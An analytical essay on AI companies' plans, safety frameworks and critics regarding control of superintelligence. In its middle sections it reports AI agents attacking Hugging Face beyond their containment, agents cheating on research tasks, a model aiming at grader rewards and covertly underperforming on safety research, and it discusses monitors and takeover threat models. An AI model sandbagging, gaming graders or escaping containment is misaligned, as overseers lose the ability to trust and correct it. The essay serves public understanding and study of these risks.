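Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark made up of games, rose abruptly. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading system scored below 1 percent. R&D World reported that Astra later scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. The adapter accounts for some of the increase, and a score can jump even when the underlying ability has grown steadily. Still, a safety team that had studied the March models would have learned little about how Astra would behave in such games. Lehane cited a "recent jump in capabilities" to explain why OpenAI now supported some state bills it had not previously endorsed.

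Even perfectly smooth growth can be too fast. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *T* months and that developers need *L* months to discover, understand and repair a fault. By the time they finish, models have become more capable by a factor of

2^(*L* / *T*)

If a repair takes six months and capability doubles every year, capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 during the repair, which probably still suits the system when it is finished. If capability doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 4. Automated research would shorten the doubling time, so it would have to shorten the repair time as well for developers to keep up.

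The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the clearest recent case of a fault appearing in time. The damage was reparable, and OpenAI learned from the attack in roughly the way the argument says developers should. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It also began requiring an alignment evaluation before wider use of Astra inside the company.

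But the lesson came from an internal test rather than a model release, and the first harm was to another company. The Stratechery interviewer pointed out that OpenAI had been talking about dangerous cyber capabilities since February, yet had not used its models to check whether its own isolated environment was secure. Brockman said that OpenAI had assigned some of its best engineers to work on a safer environment early in the year. He granted that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" for a bigger effort, but thought weaker models would have achieved much less. He may have been right, but OpenAI had still left part of the work until its models were better at it, and the fault appeared before that work was done.

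Fixes also need to carry over from one model to the next. In the interview, Brockman called Astra OpenAI's most aligned model yet. Two months later, the company released a successor, Astra 6.2. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found it "pretty misaligned", partly because it seemed to aim at whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one critic's impression, not a measurement, but it is a reason to doubt that every release will be easier to control than the last.

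### What AI could do for safety research by August 2026

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. These numbers cover all kinds of AI research. Two papers from Anthropic's research fellowship, both published that August, tested only safety research and got very different results.

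In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten faults in AI models that researchers already know how to measure. The faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

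An agent would propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once another AI model had checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

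The baseline is the small model's score before the agent retrained it. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general ability, and hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top method for each fault also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, averaging two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers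 had one attempt each while the agents' result was the best of about 150, so Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the agents' ability to make many attempts is a real advantage.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closest to what OpenAI hopes for. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten faults, against 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The weaker model had done most of the measured work of aligning the stronger one, but the two were close in ability, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only faults that people had thought to include.

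The second paper, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested AI models' judgement of proposals for safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and revised their scores after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred.

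The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts would reach 77 percent. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69 percent on pairs written in answer to different questions. Baig and colleagues therefore think future models could close the gap with human experts.

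The 77 percent agreement among human experts applies only to the clearest cases, and it doesn't measure whether the preferred research would have succeeded. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53 percent of comparisons, hardly better than chance. If experts can't easily tell good safety research from bad, they will also find it hard to train an AI to do so or to notice when the AI is wrong.

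Together, the two papers suggest that AI can already find good solutions once people have decided how to measure a problem, but is much worse at judging which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. Developers face some of the same difficulty in capability research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work of human researchers in four areas of general AI research, and found that the AI's choices fell well short. But testing usually exposes a bad idea for improving capability. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document that safety is harder to measure, and therefore to optimise, than skills such as mathematics.

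A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a share *h* of the work still needs human judgement, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Suppose AI does its part of capability and safety research ten times as fast, but people must still do 10 percent of the capability research and 40 percent of the safety research. Capability research would then run about 5.3 times as fast as before, and safety research only about 2.2 times as fast. Nobody knows the true shares, but safety could fall behind even if AI greatly sped up both. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. By September, OpenAI itself had written in *Research acceleration* that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

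The plan also requires AI agents to do research honestly. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and noted that the agents did not try hard to avoid detection. In earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra was quietly doing worse work on such research than it could.

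### Mistakes that nobody can learn from afterwards

Some failures would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) developed this objection at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argued that the plan could go wrong even if no AI model tried to sabotage it.

In the plan they describe, people first establish that one AI agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. They then use copies of it to help assess whether the next, more capable agent is safe, and each agent that passes helps assess its successor, up to superintelligence. If each step is small, the current agent should be able to do the research needed for the next one. But one badly mistaken assessment is enough to put a misaligned agent to work on all the later assessments.

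In other sciences, such mistakes can last for decades without causing harm. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment, developers may learn that an assessment was too optimistic only after they have deployed a dangerous system. Researchers cannot safely test a very powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

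AI may make those judgements harder to check. When developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, they remove the mistakes reviewers notice and leave the ones reviewers miss. Agents that share the same training may also make the same mistakes. If each of ten tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous model, and the tests fail independently, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they share one blind spot, all ten will miss it 20 percent of the time, and the extra nine will make people more confident without improving the chance of detecting it.

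OpenAI reasonably replies that learning from experience doesn't require releasing everything. In its safety document, the company expected that some models might become too risky for ordinary release. It could test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. It would also layer several defences, so that people would be harmed only if all of them failed. Lehane added that OpenAI should put certain safety standards first if meeting them required slowing the growth of capability. OpenAI also doubted that anyone could foresee every problem from theory alone, and a detailed plan written years in advance might well solve the wrong problems.

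The reply works well for faults that appear in testing, but much less well for a model that behaves well until it has real power. Layered defences offer less protection if they share a weakness. Secure testing also depends on containment, which failed in the Hugging Face case. Pachocki warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming less reliable, which weakens the reply further.

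Slowing down is also harder than it sounds. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence of critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but they used more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. This shift may have been harmless, since the restrictions applied only to Astra, but a company that wants time to learn from one model gains little if its researchers spend that time making others more capable.

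Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, found the case for continuing to develop AI circular, because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI. The argument need not be circular if today's models can be trusted to produce defences that work against tomorrow's, but the researchers have not yet shown that they can.

### Whether the belief explains the silence

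The belief that control can be solved along the way explains why OpenAI had no detailed plan to publish. A company that proposes to work out control one model at a time cannot describe the final method, and may think anyone who claims to have one is guessing. OpenAI also stated this belief publicly during the months when Altman's posts contained little about control, so the company probably didn't invent it later as an excuse. Someone who sincerely expected to learn from faults would also say more about control once the faults became serious, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2026.

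But the belief doesn't explain why neither *Reflections* nor *The Gentle Singularity* said that OpenAI expected to align superintelligence in this way. Altman could have summarised the approach in a paragraph and admitted that nobody had proved it would work for superintelligence. The safety document did both, and also covered the need to intervene in and deactivate systems that can copy themselves.

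The timing is even stronger evidence against this explanation. In 2023 OpenAI was already using iterative deployment and planning to use AI for alignment research, and its leaders spoke openly about extinction and about lacking a method of control. In September 2026 the company still had the same plan, but was calling for shared rules on when to slow or stop. OpenAI held much the same belief when its leaders were frank, when they said little and when they became frank again, so the belief cannot explain these changes. More likely, it made saying little easier, because an executive who expects ordinary work to solve a problem can leave it out of an announcement without feeling that they are hiding anything.

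Developers who intend to work out control along the way have even less reason to leave out stopping conditions. They have no plan to check their progress against, so they have more need than developers with a plan to decide beforehand which test results or incidents would make them stop. In its safety document, OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for those decisions.

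## Whether the account of control moved into company documents

OpenAI set out its stopping conditions in its Preparedness Framework, which suggests another explanation for what Altman's posts left out. Executives may have left the subject of control to specialists, who wrote about it in safety frameworks, reports on individual models and research papers. If so, these documents should contain a method for keeping control of superintelligence and the circumstances in which a company would stop, both of which the speeches lacked.

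### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company defines a threshold, which is a capability that would make a model dangerous. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, or the company can't rule it out, the framework requires certain safeguards, and someone decides whether they are good enough for the company to go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

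Testing is the hardest step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic (2026) described a related difficulty in February, when its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor.

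Later that month, Anthropic committed to a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous ones it uses only internally. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. No executive's post in 2024 or 2025 was nearly this detailed.

### What the five frameworks cover

Five of the leading companies had published frameworks by mid-2026.

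| Company | Version | Covers loss of control? | Covers systems beyond human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, undated, September 2025 or later | Yes, as one of four risks | A tier for models better than top experts, mostly exploratory |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes, as misalignment and stealth | Only through models that speed up or automate AI research |
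| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Yes, as sabotage by misaligned AI | Only through AI that replaces its researchers or doubles the pace of progress |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Yes, in two scenarios | None reported |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | Yes, mainly through tests of honesty | None reported |

All five cover loss of control in some form, partly for legal reasons. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the requirements of California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework takes its definition of loss of control from the European code. Regulators asked for some of the discussion that seems to have moved from speeches into documents.

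OpenAI's top tier comes closest to describing a superintelligence. A model in this tier is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is so stealthy that people who monitor it and read its reasoning cannot reliably tell whether it is evading their control. Yet the techniques OpenAI lists for deciding whether a model needs more safeguards are mostly monitoring, along with expert advice. OpenAI does not explain what it would use once monitoring stopped working. It also calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

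OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains in force alongside the newer document and covers a few specific dangers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that a danger has to be named and measurable before the framework applies to it. This seriously limits the framework's use for superintelligence, which might be dangerous in ways nobody has thought to test.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double pace brings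 9 × 9 = 81.

At that point Anthropic would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But it warned that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The company wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic was about as frank here as OpenAI's leaders were in 2023.

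Google DeepMind's written account of control has become firmer. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company called its misalignment levels exploratory and only illustrative. In April 2026 it added a level for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, this level concerns whether a model could undermine human control.

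The promises to stop became weaker over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready. In the second version it wrote that it might do so, and in the third it dropped the commitment. Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, but in the same revision it changed the instruction for the most dangerous level from stopping to "Develop with Mitigations".

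OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's change was the most prominent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes the company's unconditional 2023 promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, which it dropped in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model while the company has a significant lead over its competitors, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

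Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This worry is reasonable for any one company, but if every company makes the same argument, nobody stops. A reviewer for the index thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

OpenAI's framework was tested in practice in July 2026, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who thought the models might have crossed one of OpenAI's own red lines. Their uncertainty shows how hard it is for outsiders to hold a company to thresholds that it interprets itself. Still, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August showed that the frameworks have some effect.

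### Grades for existential safety

Existential safety was the industry's worst category in the July 2026 edition of the index. It covers preparations for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including plans and research for keeping them under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. The other six companies failed: Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

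The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards instead of ranking the companies against one another. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

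For existential safety, the experts considered a company's strategy, how it monitors and controls its own models internally, its technical research and its support for outside researchers. The three leading companies got most of their credit for research and for supporting outsiders. The institute found no explicit strategy from any of the three for ensuring that AGI is controlled or aligned. It also found that none of the nine companies had published a numerical limit on the risk that its control or alignment would fail. Z.ai said in the survey that it had an internal strategy but had not published it.

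Earlier editions had similar results. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December 2025. The Independent reported that none of the eight companies graded scored above a D for existential safety and that five failed. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) summarized the December finding as no company having a plan for safe superintelligence. The same five companies failed again in 2026, as did Mistral, which was new to the index. The top grade in the category was also a D in July 2025, so it had risen by a third of a letter in the year to the 2026 edition.

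Mistral objected to the institute's grading method. In a statement to Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it argued that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights. Businesses that use Mistral's models can add the safety controls they need, and independent researchers can examine the models. Mistral considered it a risk in itself for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone else.

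Mistral's point about scrutiny is fair, and a grading scheme based on company policies will tend to favour companies that keep their models closed. But this doesn't answer the criticism on existential safety. Controls that a customer adds to one copy of a model don't affect anyone else's copy, and Mistral had published neither a safety framework nor a strategy for more capable systems.

Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The institute's leanings show more plainly in one of the index's 37 indicators, which is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. That indicator counts towards a different category,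 so it should not have lowered the grades for existential safety.

The standard for existential safety is also extremely high. The institute wants companies to have detailed plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. Nobody has such a plan, so a low grade partly reflects the state of the science. The institute also relies mainly on public information, and admits it can't easily tell a poor strategy from one that a company hasn't disclosed.

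For these reasons, the letter grades are less useful than the evidence behind them. A reader who thinks the graders are too gloomy can still check whether a company has published a strategy. Some of the graders' technical criticism is more debatable. One grader rejected research on models' inner workings as a main safety strategy, partly because "detection is not prevention". But detecting a dangerous goal can prevent harm if the developer then declines to use the model. The weaker promises to pause make that response less certain.

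### How the documents compare with the speeches

The documents discuss loss of control more than the speeches do. In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical level. Two months later, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which contains no stopping condition. OpenAI has also described how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. A second AI model reads an agent's whole conversation, including its written reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to actions that may go against the user's intentions or break internal rules. Altman's posts never described an actual method of control like this.

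But the dates do not fit a simple move from speeches to documents. When Zuckerberg left loss of control out of his July 2025 letter, Meta's framework did not cover it as a separate risk either. Meta added it nine months later. Google DeepMind still considered its misalignment levels illustrative in September 2025. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also comes from a document written after *The Gentle Singularity*. Much of the documents' discussion of control was therefore too new for executives to have moved the subject there earlier.

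Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was saying more about losing control of AI as the company's policy became less binding. He published his long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and in February the company withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

The documents mostly concern the next model. This is partly by design, because a company can test only a model that exists, and OpenAI's monitoring system suits agents whose actions another model can follow. It would be unfair to call a framework a failure for not solving a problem that may be years away. But a good procedure for releasing the next model isn't a plan for superintelligence, and executives who name superintelligence as their goal need one somewhere.

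The companies' researchers have looked somewhat further ahead. In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published a long technical report on AGI, which the institute summarises in the index. The team proposed guarding against misalignment by training the model well and by securing the surrounding systems in case the training fails. A developer would have to argue from evidence either that a model could not cause severe harm or that the safeguards would catch it if it tried. But the report concerns AI about as capable as the top 1 percent of skilled adults, which is well short of superintelligence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) covered another report, in which the company accepted that developers may never fully solve alignment.

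Such work makes it hard to argue that the companies ignored control. But a company does not have to follow a research agenda, and the institute distinguishes a safety team's proposals from strategies that the company's leaders have adopted. Among the frameworks, only OpenAI's top tier and Anthropic's threshold for automated research describe anything close to superintelligence. OpenAI describes a system that people could no longer reliably monitor but gives no method for controlling it, and Anthropic declines to guarantee that it could make such advanced AI safe without help from others.

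### What reaches the public

*The Gentle Singularity* says that OpenAI is building superintelligence and that alignment needs to be solved. It does not mention OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities or its promise to halt work on a model that reached the highest level. The frameworks describe tests and safeguards at length, but someone who read only them might not realise that the same companies were aiming for something far beyond the models they were testing. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had stated both the goal of superintelligence and the lack of a method for controlling it in one short essay. By 2026 a reader had to find them in different places. Anthropic's admission that it could not guarantee the safety of very advanced AI, for example, is in a table on page 10 of its policy.

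Technical documents are a reasonable place for technical matters. Airline passengers don't need to read safety certificates, because a regulator reads them and has the power to ground the aircraft. AI companies still make most safety decisions themselves. According to the institute, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety, and its Preparedness Framework contains no requirement to notify an outside body when a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers acceptable. California and the European Union have begun to require more disclosure, and OpenAI's newer framework provides for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

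The public therefore depends mostly on journalists and campaigners to connect the warning with the goal. Like the institute, they have views of their own, and a company can dismiss their warnings more easily than a statement by its own chief executive. Krueger welcomed executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown but complained, in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, that they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

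The split also makes the companies easier to misjudge. Some people will wrongly conclude from the posts that developers have no safeguards. Others will hear that a company has a safety framework and assume it covers superintelligence. An executive could prevent both mistakes in a short passage. In November 2025, OpenAI stated both the danger of superintelligence and the need to control it in two sentences.

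## How critics responded

Journalists, campaigners and some of the companies' own staff publicly said much of what executives had left out, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Some think companies could build a superintelligence and nobody could control it. Others think the goal is a fantasy or a sales pitch, so there is nothing to control. Many also object that a handful of companies chose the goal for everyone else. Critics often make several of these complaints together, although some contradict each other.

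### Critics who think nobody could control it

Zvi Mowshowitz answered *The Gentle Singularity* almost line by line in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thanked Altman for publishing the post, then reduced its plan to three steps: solve alignment, make superintelligence cheap and widespread, and muddle through. He complained that Altman had not dealt with the technical side at all.

Mowshowitz also thought that Altman's aims conflict. Altman wanted AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and he also wanted to give each user a lot of freedom. A system can't do both when a user asks for something that most people would reject. Altman left it to society to set the bounds and wrote that the sooner this conversation started, the better. Mowshowitz replied that society did not seem capable of having that conversation, and that Altman had just passed up a chance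 to start it.

Mowshowitz also rejected Altman's confidence that people adapt to almost anything. He said that nobody adapts to decapitation, and that people cannot adapt to competing with something sufficiently more capable than they are. In chess, for example, a human and a computer playing together could for a while beat a computer alone, until the human had nothing left to contribute. He saw the same thing happening in other fields, which would leave people little to do in the "merge" with machines that Altman described.

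Mowshowitz defended Altman on one point. Altman had written that a much richer society could consider new policies, but he had named none. Mowshowitz thought it sensible to leave them out, because any proposal would involve painful trade-offs and would draw attacks long before anyone had to choose. This defence doesn't extend to control, because developers need a method of control before they have the system, while people can decide how to share wealth after it exists.

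People who shared Mowshowitz's fears disagreed about how well Altman had stated the problem. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the comparison with social media feeds misleadingly made alignment look like a choice between short-term and long-term goals. Lifland was more afraid that developers would be unable to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Jeffrey Ladish, another safety researcher, thought Altman had the right target but was "wildly optimistic".

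Mowshowitz assumed that superintelligence would turn out badly by default. Three months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers adjust billions of numbers in a model until its output scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and that nobody can read off what goals the model ends up with. Drives that produced good behaviour in training may lead to quite different behaviour once the model has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but provide almost no energy.

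Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such skewed goals would harm people even without hating them, because it would take the energy and materials they live on for its own purposes, and they would be unable to stop it. They also argue that a control method tested on weaker systems would have to work the first time it was used on a system able to overpower its makers. They want an international ban on developing superintelligence.

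In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a more cautious version of the same case. He argues that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, that developers could do so fairly soon, and that unless they take care, the machine's goals may be very different from ours. He supports the last claim partly with two older ideas: almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. He concludes that catastrophe is a serious risk rather than certain.

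The certainty in the book's title is the easiest part to attack. Suppose a reader gives an 80 percent chance to each of three claims: that a superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend, that it could overpower people, and that it would then kill them. Multiplying these gives about a 51 percent chance that all three are true. That is far from certain, but it is a much higher risk than most people would accept, so the case for stopping doesn't depend on the certainty in the title.

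The behaviour of existing models offers a better reply. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic say more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time, although the consequences are worse when they don't. If that trend continued, training would produce strange goals less reliably than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But the trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has good goals and a model that merely recognises a test would both behave well.

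### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project.

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the call for a ban. So did Steve Wozniak of Apple, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and two prominent figures on the American right, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists five Nobel laureates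 and several religious leaders.

The latest counts of the statement's signatures conflict. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 in October 2025. A list of the institute's open letters gave 134,015 in June 2026, but the statement's own page showed 71,390 a month later, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The figure of 71,390 is safer to quote because it comes from the page where people sign.

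Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, but none of them is among the signatories Hardin lists. The warning committed them to nothing, whereas this statement would have required them to give up the goal, at least for a time. It also reverses the burden of proof in the companies' safety frameworks, which let developers continue unless testing reveals a danger. Under the statement, they would stop until scientists agreed that continuing was safe.

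Scientists might never agree that a superintelligence can be controlled, since they would have only indirect evidence until someone built one. Supporters could reply that nobody should build it if the evidence can't support doing so. That reply is consistent, but it makes the proposal close to a permanent ban, which not all supporters seem to want. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed the proposal, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

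The organisers also defined superintelligence inconsistently, though a law would need a clear threshold. The statement's page describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's press release describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers could reach the second threshold well before the first, so whether a company could be prosecuted might depend on which one applied.

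### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Five days later, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reported that his resignation had drawn 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

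Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they were trying to reach superintelligence first because they thought no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. According to CTech, he suggested that avoiding a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A reporter at Fortune (2026) still found that the post left people anxious and unsure what to do next.

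In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. An executive who fears extinction may therefore keep quiet because the fear sounds mad, rather than to please investors. The Center for AI Safety had given a similar reason for its 2023 statement, saying that people found it hard to voice their worst concerns. But Coxon named nobody, and he was a researcher who did not help executives prepare their announcements. Some executives had also begun to speak more openly by the time he wrote.

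Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that he was speaking for himself and that more senior employees were more concerned.

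Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate that nobody can check. His admission that there was no plan is much better evidence, because he leads the people who would write one. It means that even the company that talks about the danger most had no method for its executives to describe. OpenAI had made nearly the same admission in 2023. Lacking a method doesn't explain why the executives didn't say so, since Hubinger did in one sentence.

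### Critics who think the goal is empty

Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He said he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in AGI. If he was right, executives had no need to explain how they would control a superintelligence, because it would not exist.

Mensch was talking about AGI, not superintelligence, and was giving his view of his rivals' motives. People with religious hopes for a machine may still build it. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025) also notes that Mensch wanted light regulation in Europe, which would give him a reason to play down the dangers. His disbelief has become harder to defend. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were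 openly invoking the arrival of AGI by September 2026.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a much more detailed case the day after Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he asked what kind of system Hubinger could have in mind. His answer was an agent, which he described as an ordinary program running in a loop. The program prompts a language model for the next action, given its goal and current situation. It then carries out whatever the model suggests, records what happened and repeats the process.

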